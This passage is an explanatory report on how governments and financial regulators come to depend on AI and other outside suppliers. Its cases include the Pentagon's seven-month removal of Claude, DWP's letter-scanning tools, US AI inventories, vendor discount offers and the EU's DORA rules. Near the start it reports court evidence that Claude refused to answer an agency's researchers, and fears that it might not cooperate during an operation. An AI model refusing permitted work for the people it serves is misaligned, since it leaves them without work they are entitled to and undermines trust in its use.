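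The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law. The majority held that the government did not need to show hostile intent, only that the department reasonably feared Claude might not cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The evidence included Claude's refusals to answer researchers at one agency, and a claim that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority also thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation. The dissenting judge would have required malicious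 intent under this law too.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to the request because it had reversed similar rulings before.

The litigation does not explain why the exit took so long, though it may have given staff another reason to wait. Lin had blocked the government's orders in March, but she made clear that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude and change supplier. It could have switched Claude off on any day of the seven months.

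Contractors had less control over the change than the Pentagon. Their biggest customer had forbidden them to use Claude, although their supplier had not failed or raised its prices and their own software still worked. Trade associations told the California court that members had lost contracts and that workflows were in disarray. Some companies had products containing work done with Claude's help, and had no clear guidance on whether they had to remove it. A company can remove a model from its servers in an afternoon, but finding every piece of code the model helped to write is much harder, especially if nobody kept a record.

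The department ordered contractors to assess and report how far they relied on Anthropic, which suggests that it didn't already know. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it. At least one partner outside defence moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that companies using Anthropic's models in federal work remain exposed to disruption until Anthropic wins. An ordinary service contract is little help against this kind of interruption, because it covers the supplier's failures and not a government's decision to ban the supplier. (Financial regulators already require many banks to plan for the loss of an important supplier.)

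### A change of supplier

Michael calls the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". In May he said the military would never again be "single-threaded" on one vendor, and by then he had made agreements with eight AI developers. Defense One reports that Rand Waldron, an executive at Oracle, which sells cloud computing to the government, told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that the department wanted to replace Anthropic with four suppliers.

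This greatly reduces the department's dependence on any single company. Suppose each supplier's model is unavailable 1% of the time. With one supplier, analysts have no model for about three and a half days a year. With four suppliers whose failures are unrelated, the chance that all their models are down at once is one in a hundred million, or less than a second a year. But failures are often related. If the models share a network that is down for nine hours a year, analysts have no model for those nine hours, no matter how many suppliers the department has.

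The models could also fail together for a reason less visible than a network failure. Michael expects the leading models to become more alike over time, which would make it easier to replace one with another. That similarity could also make them more likely to misread a document in the same way, in which case a second model would be a poor check on the first.

The phase-out was never meant to reduce dependence on AI, and it did not. Apart from the tasks that people moved back to Excel, the department moved Claude's work to other models. It was also encouraging staff to use AI more. One official told Vincent that he would not look at his team's work unless they had run it through AI at least once. He reasoned, fairly, that people need practice with a new skill, but the rule gives them no practice in doing the work without AI.

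The amount of work has probably grown too. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at a Washington think tank, told CBS News in March that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day, with AI doing analysis that used to take days. Nobody has published how many of those targets analysts could handle without AI. If they could handle 100, the department's fallback capacity would be 10%, even with every analyst still there and just as skilled. Fallback capacity fell in the invented office because the number of officers fell, but it can fall just as far when the staff stays the same and the workload rises to what the machine can handle.

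If the Pentagon lost its models, it could choose to process fewer targets, just as the English government accepted more generous grades. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT and Grok has not tested whether analysts could do the work without models, or whether commanders would accept fewer targets in a war.

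## Government agencies taking up AI in 2025 and 2026

By the time the Pentagon had to remove Claude, its staff had spent more than a year building on it. Many civilian agencies have only recently started using AI to sort letters, process claims and draft documents, often with fewer staff than before. They could probably still return to doing many of these tasks without AI.

### A letter to the Department for Work and Pensions

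Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits and state pensions. It handles its own forms with automatic rules, but people also send it ordinary letters, which it calls "whitemail". Two AI tools scan about 25,000 of these documents a day, according to *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a description that DWP published in November 2025. The Vulnerability Scanner looks for eight kinds of vulnerability, such as financial hardship or a risk of suicide. Whitemail Insights sorts letters into nine themes so that they reach the right benefit team.

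Suppose a woman sends DWP a handwritten letter saying she has left a violent partner and giving her new address. DWP's mail unit scans the letter, and software converts her handwriting to text and removes her personal details. Software then checks the text for signs of vulnerability. If it detects domestic abuse, it adds the letter's reference number and theme to a daily list. An analytics team assesses the list and passes her case to a benefit team or to specialist support, where someone can open the original scan and decide whether she needs help.

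If the scanner detects nothing, the letter goes to the second tool, which might label it "change of address". Her benefit team would then receive it as a routine request.

Both tools use BART, a language model from Facebook's AI researchers that is far smaller than the models behind today's chatbots. The software turns each theme into a short statement, such as "this letter is about financial hardship", and BART calculates a score for how strongly the letter supports it. The scanner flags the letter when the score passes a threshold DWP has set.

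### Who would notice a missed flag

Whoever handles the woman's change of address is most likely to notice the miss. DWP expects its staff to assess every document case by case, whatever the tools find. A caseworker who reads the whole letter can still arrange help, though later than if the scanner had flagged it. If the caseworker trusts the label, types in the new address and closes the letter, the miss will go unnoticed. The woman can't complain, because she doesn't know that a scanner should have flagged her. DWP also offers no appeal, on the grounds that the tools don't affect anyone's benefit.

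DWP's own checks detect false alarms better than misses. Before launch, its developers tested the model on at least 15 made-up documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed. DWP writes that the model "performed without failure" on the test data, which could mean that it classified every document correctly or only that it ran. Even if it classified all 15 documents for a theme correctly, that would be consistent with a true miss rate as high as 18% for that theme, and real letters are messier than made-up ones.

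After launch, staff reviewed the model's output every day and adjusted the thresholds. DWP reports that this improved *precision*, the share of flagged letters that come from vulnerable people. Raising a threshold usually improves precision but lowers *recall*, the share of vulnerable people's letters that the scanner catches, because the scanner then flags only the clearest cases. DWP measured recall during testing but has not published the result.

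Someone has to read letters that the scanner did not flag to measure how many it misses. Suppose that 250 of a day's 25,000 letters come from vulnerable people and the scanner misses 25 of them. About one in 1,000 unflagged letters would then be a miss, and a reviewer who read 40 unflagged letters every working day would find about ten misses in a year. That would be enough for a rough estimate and would take perhaps an hour a day. DWP does not describe any such check. It also states that it identified no key risk at any stage, although missing a letter from someone considering suicide is a fairly obvious one.

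Even so, DWP does not appear to depend on the scanner. It calls the tool an additional service and reports that its casework continues as before. Switching the scanner off would delay help for some people, perhaps badly, but the department would still answer its post.

This could change without anyone deciding to change it. Caseworkers might stop looking for signs of distress because they assume the scanner does. DWP might also reassign the people who used to sort the letters. At one minute each, sorting 25,000 letters by hand would take about 417 hours, a day's work for nearly 60 people. DWP lists less manual sorting among the tools' benefits, but has not published how many people still do it.

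### Britain's transparency records

DWP's description follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for explaining to the public how a government body uses an algorithm. The government published the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government in 2024. By May 2025 there were 59 records, according to *AI as Infrastructure* (Thompson, 2026), an essay on a sociology teaching website. Nobody can say whether these cover nearly all the relevant tools or a small fraction, because departments identify their own tools and there is no independent count.

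In a case before the ICO, Britain's information regulator, DWP explained that departments must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences a decision with public effect or deals directly with the public. The case concerned details that DWP had withheld because it planned to publish them later. The Guardian covered the letter tools in Booth (2025), *White Mail The DWP's automated letter reader*, ten months before their official record appeared. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complains more broadly in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department now withholds information about its algorithms that it used to disclose.

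Thompson argues that governments now come to depend on AI before anyone has described that dependence. Railways took decades to build, which left time for people to object and for Parliament to pass laws, whereas a department can buy a tool and reorganise a service around it within a financial year. He thinks that once a letter-sorting system has run for two years, with staffing and targets arranged around it, it can't just be turned off as an experiment. This is plausible as a general account of how dependence forms, but if DWP's description of its casework is accurate, DWP could turn off the Vulnerability Scanner as an experiment.

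### Counting AI in the US government

US federal agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The figures come from inventories that agencies submit each year to the White House Office of Management and Budget.

Part of the growth in reported AI use comes from better reporting, and growing use does not prove dependence. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, an increase that makes up more than a quarter of the government's total increase that year. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that the agency had started including research projects and had not greatly changed how it used AI (FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Brookings also found that some agencies count statistical software such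 as R and Stata as AI.

Even the size of the increase is uncertain. Brookings puts it at 69%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105%. Both give the same 2025 total, so their 2024 totals must differ. The lower 2024 total, 1,757, may come from an early edition of that year's inventory, which the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) describes as current on 16 December 2024.

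US federal agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the 3,611 AI uses listed for 2025, or about half, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). They had retired about 9% and were still building or buying most of the others.

The inventories also understate some of the most widespread uses. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency can report each of 20 common uses of commercial software once, however many offices use the software. The 20 include drafting documents, summarising long reports and writing code. An OMB official, Eric Ueland, said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Most offices would need staff who could draft and summarise if their software stopped working, so a gradual loss of those skills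 would matter. The inventories record these uses in the least detail.

The Pentagon does not have to submit an AI inventory, so even complete and accurate inventories from every agency that does would not have shown that the Pentagon's classified networks had only one language model.

### What the forms leave out

Neither government asks the questions that would reveal dependence. The table gives the nearest thing that each of them does ask for.

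| Measure of dependence | Closest item in the US inventory | Closest item in the UK record |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback capacity | Whether a high-impact use has a "fail-safe" | What process the department used before |
| Exit cost | The supplier's name | The supplier's name, its role and how the department chose it |
| Share of outputs checked | Whether operators receive training and whether monitoring exists | A description of how people review the output |

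An agency could answer every question honestly and still not know whether it could manage without its AI tool. For example, a fail-safe might be a switch that stops the system when it goes wrong. This prevents further harm, but someone still has to do the work. Similarly, DWP's description of human review explains what staff are supposed to do with a letter, but not how often they read more than the label.

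Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk. Agencies also disagree about what counts as high-impact, which depends on whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Immigration and Customs Enforcement excluded systems whose output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, called its systems high-impact even though staff did not rely on the output alone. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that the definition was extremely narrow. An American version of DWP's scanner might well fall outside it because a person decides whether to help, even though perhaps nobody looks at the letters the scanner misses.

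Agencies could learn about exit costs from the inventories at little extra expense. About 325 of the 3,611 uses (nine per cent) are retired, meaning that somebody has stopped using or developing the system. OMB requires agencies to list a retired use for one more year, but does not ask how long the withdrawal took, what it cost or who does the work now. Many of these systems were probably small pilots that nobody missed, but a few may have been as instructive as the accounting firm's program.

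### Fewer people to take over

While agencies were adopting AI, they were also losing staff. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, covers 22 large agencies. Their civilian workforce fell 11.3% between December 2024 and January 2026, from 2,268,585 to 2,012,614. About 378,000 people left and 127,000 joined. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, lost 13.7% of its staff and hired 91 people all year. The workforce does not seem to have recovered since. *Workforce Changes* (2026), from OPM, the government's personnel office, shows 258,108 fewer federal employees in September 2026 than in January 2025, although some of the military figures are incomplete.

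The president ordered agencies to make these cuts, and AI did not cause them directly. Of those who left, 83% had retired or resigned, many in return for months of paid leave. Many people left the federal government first, and agencies then had to find another way to do the work, whereas in the invented office the software arrived first and made the officers look unnecessary.

The effect on fallback capacity is the same in either order. If a department could just manage its work by hand with its 2024 staff, and then lost 17.7% of them, as the Department of Agriculture did, it could do about 82% of the work by hand afterwards. This assumes that the people who left were no better at the job than those who stayed. (Counts of Agriculture's losses vary. Henderson (2026) reports that its inspector general counted 20,306 departures by June 2025 from a workforce of 110,384, a larger starting figure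 than GAO's 91,047.)

The largest inventories do not show that the agencies with the deepest staff cuts reported the most AI, a pattern that might be expected if agencies were using AI to replace the people they had lost. The table gives exact numbers of uses for NASA and Energy, and estimates for the others based on percentages that Brookings published.

| Agency | AI uses reported for 2025 | Change in staff, Dec 2024 to Jan 2026 |
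|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | about 445 | −19.6% |
| NASA | 425 | −20.7% |
| Veterans Affairs | about 370 | −7.3% |
| Energy | 340 | −29.4% |
| Justice | about 315 | −8.8% |
| Homeland Security | about 240 | −0.9% |
| Social Security | about 33 | −13.7% |

The Department of Homeland Security lost hardly any staff and reports about seven times as many uses of AI as the Social Security Administration, which lost more than an eighth of its staff. But the number of uses is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because one system that reads every disability claim would matter more than 50 small research projects.

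### "Untenable"

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington in October 2026 that he thought the cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks or approves what the AI does. He said "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas wanted the tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

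Rojas's conditions were that AI agents should have as few permissions as possible, and should run without a person only where the agency had analysed its networks, managed its risks well and set up a buffer zone between its own systems and the outside world. Agriculture would also monitor the networks and tools continuously. These precautions are sensible for the IT security work he manages, because they would catch an agent that connects to a system it shouldn't use. If anyone applied his reasoning to grant applications, though, the precautions would miss an agent that wrongly rejected a farmer's application while staying within its permissions.

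Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed. He favoured keeping people in the loop, and compared using AI to giving a child a gun, where the adult remains responsible. Other speakers took positions in between. Bill Watkins of the National Nuclear Security Administration said that his agency approves only specific models, so that it can trust their output, and monitors them continuously. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health wanted rules for data and spending in place early, because adding them later would be "like herding cats".

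Rojas and Phogat may differ partly because of staffing. Over the year, Rojas's department, Agriculture, lost more than a sixth of its staff, while Homeland Security, which includes Phogat's agency, lost less than 1%. It is easier to insist on human review when there are still people to do it. But if Rojas is right that his department has too few people to check the output, it would also struggle to take the work back.

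### What agencies gain

There is still a strong case for using these tools where the alternative is a long wait. Booth reports that before DWP had its letter tools, staff could take weeks to get through the post, and some of the people in greatest need got help too late. A scanner that misses some of these people may still be much better than making everyone wait.

Some services would hardly be possible without software. A second DWP tool scans the messages that people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, send to the department through their online journals. According to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025), it checks two million messages a month for words that suggest a risk of harm. If staff spent 30 seconds on each message, reading them all would take more than 16,000 hours a month, which the department would be unlikely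 to fund.

A new service like this doesn't fit the definition of dependence neatly. No one at DWP ever screened every journal message by hand, so staff have no earlier skill to lose. But once the department has promised to spot people at risk, it can't keep that promise without the tool. DWP depends on the tool only if it treats the screening as part of its duty rather than as a bonus.

Elsewhere the gains are smaller. Gray Barrett of the State Department estimates that its chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average, Will reports. If all of the department's 27,403 employees saved that much, it would gain the working time of about 1,370 people. The department lost more than 4,200 employees in 2025, so even on this generous assumption the chatbot would make up for only about a third of them. Without StateChat, the average user would lose about 5% of their working week,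 which would be inconvenient but manageable. Barrett's estimate may be off, because people often misjudge how much time they save.

### Free upgrades from Microsoft

The way an agency buys software can also lock it in. The clearest recent example concerns security software, not AI. In 2021, after Russian hackers had stolen data from several agencies, President Biden asked technology companies for help. Microsoft promised $150 million in technical services and gave federal customers up to a year's free use of the security features in its G5 licence, which costs nearly 60% more than the G3 licence that many of them had.

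An investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, drew on interviews with eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer. An earlier free trial of a single auditing tool had attracted fewer agencies than Microsoft hoped. Karan Sondhi, a former salesperson, explained that agencies don't necessarily use free software, because installing it and retraining staff is so much trouble. This time Microsoft sent consultants to do both. This spared agencies the initial cost, but any agency that later wanted to switch would have to pay someone to repeat the installation and training.

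Salespeople also advised departments to drop rival security products, which the upgrade had made "redundant". Doing so saved money immediately but left agencies without their old products when the free year ended. According to the former employees, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military services, later paid for G5. Eve Lyon, a lawyer who spent four decades in federal procurement, said the offer was "not like a free sample at Costco", because the agencies had changed how they worked and would have to pay a lot to change again.

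Microsoft replied that the government had asked for help, and that agencies were free to choose other suppliers but kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department said it had evaluated several vendors. John Sherman, its chief information officer at the time, said it had no special preference for Microsoft but added, "we knew it worked".

The renewals alone don't prove lock-in, because satisfied customers also renew. Agencies had refused to pay for G5 for years, often because they already had other products that did some of the same things, and they paid only after Microsoft had installed it, which suggests lock-in. But the hacking had shown them that their security was worse than they thought, so they might have chosen G5 in 2022 even without a free year. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and Sondhi now works for a competitor. However, the salespeople's accounts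 of what they were trying to achieve are consistent, and several said that forecasts of who would end up paying were part of the plan.

### ChatGPT for a dollar

AI companies have since made the government similar offers. In August 2025 OpenAI offered each federal agency ChatGPT for a year for $1 (*Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce*, 2025). The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, announced Claude at the same price (GSA, 2025) and then xAI's Grok for 42 cents (GSA, 2025). Dudley, who has reported for ProPublica on Microsoft's dealings with the government, sees the same pattern in these offers and warns that there is no such thing as a free lunch (*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, 2026).

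Several of the offers were due to end on 30 September 2026. FedScoop reported in August that, under Google's terms, customers "must renew at a per user price", while OpenAI's subscriptions did not renew automatically. A General Services Administration official said some companies had agreed to extend their offers and others were preparing new ones (FedScoop, 2026).

OpenAI's next agreement started on 1 October and runs for 27 months, with a 50% discount and charges based on how much an agency uses (GSA). It drops the company's usual fee of $15 per user per month, MeriTalk reports. That is a real concession, since the fee would have come to $1.8 million a year for an agency with 10,000 users. An agency that uses ChatGPT a little will pay little, but its bill will rise with every task that staff hand over, and will be harder to cut if they have forgotten how to do those tasks themselves. Microsoft's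 salespeople similarly expected their free upgrades to "spin the meter" on the company's cloud service.

Chatbots should be easier to replace than a security suite, at least for now. Agencies could get several of them almost free at the same time, and people can type the same questions into any of them. This helps explain why, in February 2026, about six months after the $1 offer, several civilian agencies could block Claude within days, while the Pentagon needed seven months.

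An agency finds it harder to leave a supplier that has built a tool into its work. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the deployed federal AI uses for which agencies gave details, compared with about half of those not yet deployed. To replace such a supplier, an agency needs employees who understand the system well enough to specify a new one. Yet the government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise since the start of 2025. Many of the specialists it had hired shortly before then were still on probation when the job cuts began, which made them easier to dismiss.

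## Financial regulators, credit ratings and outside AI suppliers

American and British departments report their AI tools but don't have to show that they could manage without them. The European Union is stricter with banks, which must tell a regulator which technology suppliers they use and how hard each important one would be to replace. Before this duty took effect, financial regulators had already seen dependence on credit rating agencies go badly wrong. For decades their own rules had made banks, insurers and funds act on the ratings of a few agencies, and in 2007 and 2008 the agencies reversed thousands of those ratings within months.

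### How an opinion became a rule

A *credit rating* is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The largest agencies are S&P, Moody's and Fitch. S&P's grades run from AAA, for the safest debt, down to D, for debt in default. Debt rated BBB− or higher is called "investment grade", and anything lower is called "high yield" or "junk". Analysts decide the grades with the help of statistical models, which in 2007 did not use modern AI. The automatic step came afterwards, when other institutions applied rules that made each grade a reason to buy, hold or sell.

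A credit rating agency can study a company once and spare thousands of investors from each doing the same work, which a small pension fund might not be able to do at all. US regulators started using ratings in 1936, when they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using them to decide how much capital brokers needed. Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, did the same for banks in many countries.

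*Capital* is the part of a bank's funding that comes mainly from shareholders and absorbs losses. Under the simpler version of Basel II, a bank needed capital equal to 8% of an asset's value, multiplied by a risk weight. The weight for a security made from bundled mortgages depended on its credit rating. The table shows the capital a bank needed for a $100 million holding.

| Rating | Risk weight | Capital needed |
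|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A+ to A− | 50% | $4 million |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 100% | $8 million |
| BB+ to BB− | 350% | $28 million |
| B+ or lower | full deduction from capital | $100 million |

If an agency cut the security from AAA to BB, the bank had to find another $26.4 million or sell it. A fund that could hold only investment-grade debt might have to sell too. Many private contracts also required a company to hand over cash or securities as collateral if an agency downgraded it.

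The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, calls these sudden jumps "cliff effects". Its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) attributes them to the "hard wiring" of ratings into laws and regulations, which gives many institutions a reason to act alike at the same time. The FSB also claims that official use of ratings had made investors less able to assess credit themselves. This is the same loss of skill as at the accounting firm, on a much larger scale, although the FSB offers no measurements and many small funds probably never had the skill.

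### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

Before the crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and divided each one into slices, with the top slice first in line for payment. They then bundled slices from many securities into *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs) and divided those too. The sellers paid the rating agencies, which rated a large share of these slices AAA. An agency could earn up to $135,000 for rating a mortgage security and $750,000 for a CDO (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis*, 2011). Internal emails showed that agency staff knew some ratings would not hold.

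Homeowners fell behind on their payments, and in July 2007 Moody's and S&P began downgrading in bulk. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted more than 2,000 downgrades in November 2007 alone. Agencies cut 500 slices by more than ten notches, enough to take a security from AAA to junk. *S&P makes further mass RMBS downgrades*, from the trade publication Risk.net, describes a single announcement covering 6,389 mortgage securities worth $270.1 billion at issue, or about 46% of the subprime securities S&P had rated between January 2006 and June 2007. The Senate subcommittee found that more than 90% of the AAA ratings given to mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007 eventually fell to junk.

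A bank with one downgraded bond can sell it to someone else, but in 2008 the likely buyers followed the same rules and held downgraded bonds too. AIG, a large American insurer, had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities under contracts that required more collateral if its own rating fell. When the agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008, its trading partners could demand billions of dollars that it did not have, and the government rescued it the next day.

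Insurers' trading records give some idea of how much this pressure affected prices. Merrill, Nadauld and colleagues (2012), in *Did Capital Requirements and Fair Value Accounting Spark Fire Sales in Distressed Mortgage-Backed Securities?*, examined 5,014 repeat transactions in mortgage securities between 2006 and 2009. Some insurers were short of capital because of operating losses unrelated to the quality of their mortgage securities, and also had to record a fall in those securities' market value. They sold comparable securities at much lower prices than other insurers did. Differences in quality can't easily explain the gap, so these insurers probably accepted low prices because they needed to repair their capital. The study tests capital pressure combined with an accounting rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ratings.

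The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations called the July 2007 downgrades the most immediate cause of the financial crisis. This overstates the ratings' power, since the loans would have gone bad whatever grade the agencies gave them. The rules tied to ratings affected how many institutions had to respond to the downgrades at once, and how quickly.

### American insurers replace one set of judges with another

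The 50 states regulate American insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). After the credit ratings of mortgage securities collapsed, the NAIC decided in 2009 to stop using ratings to set insurers' capital charges on these securities. It did so partly because it considered the ratings inaccurate and partly because, according to the NAIC, keeping them would have raised life insurers' charges from about $2 billion to more than $14 billion.

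Becker and Opp (2013), in *Replacing Ratings*, studied what replaced credit ratings. Regulators paid two investment companies, Pimco and BlackRock, to assess the securities, which removed the conflict of interest that arises when a seller pays for its own rating. Both companies also traded in financial markets and could have misused their role, but Becker and Opp found no evidence that anyone had exploited the system for trading.

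The reform also weakened the capital rules. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, found that it removed the required buffer against unexpected losses on mortgage securities, but not on other bonds. Insurers then became much more likely to keep a downgraded mortgage security than another downgraded asset, especially if they were short of money. The reform therefore reduced the pressure to sell by letting insurers carry the same risk with less capital, which regulators could have done without replacing the ratings.

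BlackRock later became the only supplier of the models for residential and commercial mortgage securities for three years, reducing the number of outside assessors again, as GlobalCapital's *Blackrock takes RMBS contract from Pimco for NAIC modelling* reports. An error in its model could therefore affect every insurer's capital charge for these securities at once. The regulators never gave up ratings for other investments. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) describes a system that still uses the agencies' grades alongside the regulators' own reviews.

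### Thirteen years to delete a reference

The US Congress responded more broadly in Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The section requires every federal agency to review any regulation that calls for an assessment of creditworthiness, as the SEC explained in its 2015 rule on money market funds. The agency must then replace references to credit ratings with another standard.

In June 2023 the SEC removed references to credit ratings from Regulation M, after proposals in 2008, 2011 and 2022. *Statement on Removing References of Credit Ratings from Regulation M* calls this the sixth and final set of such changes. The regulation restricts firms from buying a security while they are helping to sell it, with an exception for investment-grade debt that used to depend on agency ratings. The exception now covers ordinary bonds if the issuer's probability of default is below a set threshold.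 Firms can use a commercially available model to estimate that probability, so a software supplier can take the place of the rating agency.

The FSB had foreseen this kind of substitution. FSB (2014), a review of its members' progress, warned against replacing ratings with a small number of other measures, because investors would then all follow those instead. The FSB also doubted that banks' own models were the answer, because regulators had found them hard to compare and sometimes unreliable. It considered the American reforms the most comprehensive, but saw slow progress almost everywhere on developing alternatives to ratings. Almost all central banks still used ratings in some way, such as to decide which securities to accept as collateral. In a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, every pension fund used ratings, and more than 90% had formal guidelines directing their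 use.

The EU aimed to delete all references to credit ratings from its financial rules by 2020, provided it had found suitable alternatives. Its capital rules for banks still use ratings.

Removing ratings from the law would not have been enough to end reliance on them, because private investors also write them into contracts. *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets* (Baghai, Becker and Pitschner, 2022) used text analysis to search bond funds' investment mandates, which say what a manager may buy. In the US, the share of mandates that referred to ratings rose from 90.0% in 2010 to 94.4% in 2020. In Europe, it rose from 46.8% in 2012 to 65.8% in 2021. The mandates also mattered in practice, since funds that promised investment-grade corporate bonds held 96% of their corporate bonds in that category.

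Baghai and colleagues suggest several reasons why funds still use credit ratings. Most of these funds hold company, municipal or government bonds, while the worst ratings failures involved bundled mortgages, so managers may still trust the ratings they use. Competition may also push managers to promise investors limits that anyone can check. Or ratings may persist because everyone else uses them, much as people keep an old keyboard layout. This would be a kind of lock-in that no single fund could end, because if a fund invented a better measure of risk, its clients couldn't use it to compare that fund with others.

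By the definitions used earlier, the large banks mostly relied on ratings rather than depended on them, because many had their own models. Small pension funds had no such alternative. When regulators tried to rewrite their rules, they found that they had no alternative either.

### How DORA works

No financial regulation requires banks to use AI from a particular company, so dependence on AI suppliers would have to develop through private choices, as the funds' use of ratings did. The EU has tried to make such dependence visible early through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025 to about 20 kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers and payment companies.

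Suppose a bank pays to use a language model that runs on the supplier's computers and reads the payslips and bank statements in mortgage applications. The bank first decides whether the model supports a "critical or important" function. A function counts if its disruption would materially harm the bank's finances, the continuity of its services or its ability to meet the conditions of its licence. Mortgage lending would probably qualify at a bank that does little else.

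Before signing, the bank must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already depends on it for other things. The contract must give the bank the right to inspect the supplier, and must require the supplier to keep the service running for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere.

The bank then enters the contract in a register of all its digital suppliers, and its national regulator can demand the full register. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank must also record how it could stop using the supplier.

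| Entry in the register | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of replacing the supplier | from easy to impossible, on a four-point scale |
| Exit plan | yes or no |
| Difficulty of taking the service back in-house | easy, difficult or highly complex |
| Effect of stopping the service | low, medium, high or not assessed |
| Alternative supplier identified | yes, no or not assessed |

These entries come far closer to measuring exit cost and fallback capacity than anything in the American AI inventories or the British transparency records, but they are still opinions. "Highly complex" could describe an exit that takes three months or three years, and a bank doesn't have to report how many mortgage applications its staff could read by hand at short notice.

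The exit plan must cover what happens if the supplier fails, provides a worse service or loses the contract. It must name alternatives and explain how the bank would move its data and keep lending in the meantime. DORA also requires firms to test these plans "sufficiently" and review them from time to time.

### When AI falls under DORA

DORA has no separate category for AI. It covers ongoing digital and data services from suppliers, so a subscription to a hosted model counts just as a subscription to payroll software does. The duty to plan an exit depends on what the service is used for, not on how advanced the technology is. A bank that uses a chatbot to summarise meetings would enter it in the register but would not normally need an exit plan. The bank would almost certainly need one if the same model decided which card payments to block.

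A bank may have no supplier to record if it runs, on its own machines, a model that anyone can download, because the developer provides no continuing service. Nobody can cut the bank off by withdrawing its copy. But if the model misreads a certain kind of payslip, it does so at every bank that uses it, and no register would show that those banks use the same model.

### Supervising the suppliers

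National regulators send the registers to three European authorities, one each for banking, insurance and markets. The authorities use the registers to identify suppliers whose failure could disrupt the whole financial system. They consider how many firms use a supplier, how important those firms are, whether the firms use it for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it.

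The first list, published in November 2025, contained 19 companies. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data and software companies such as Bloomberg and SAP, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks often get models through a cloud company, so European supervisors can examine part of that supply through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. But the cloud company did not train every model it sells, and it may not be able to explain why one has started to behave differently.

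One of the three authorities becomes each listed company's lead overseer. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If a company obstructs an investigation, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. The company can decline a recommendation if it explains why. National regulators can then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or stop using the service. Banks would then be in the same position as the Pentagon when it had to remove Claude, so the effectiveness of the regulators' strongest power depends on the quality of the banks' exit plans.

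Britain has a similar regime for *critical third parties*. The Treasury chooses the companies, and the Bank of England and two other regulators supervise them under rules that took effect on 1 January 2025. The rules require a designated company to map its supply chain, report serious incidents and test how it would cope with severe disruption. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon Web Services' ordinary cloud infrastructure, unrelated to AI, interrupted services at Lloyds and other British banks. A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had still not designated any companies. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI and urged the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year.

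### What regulators can see

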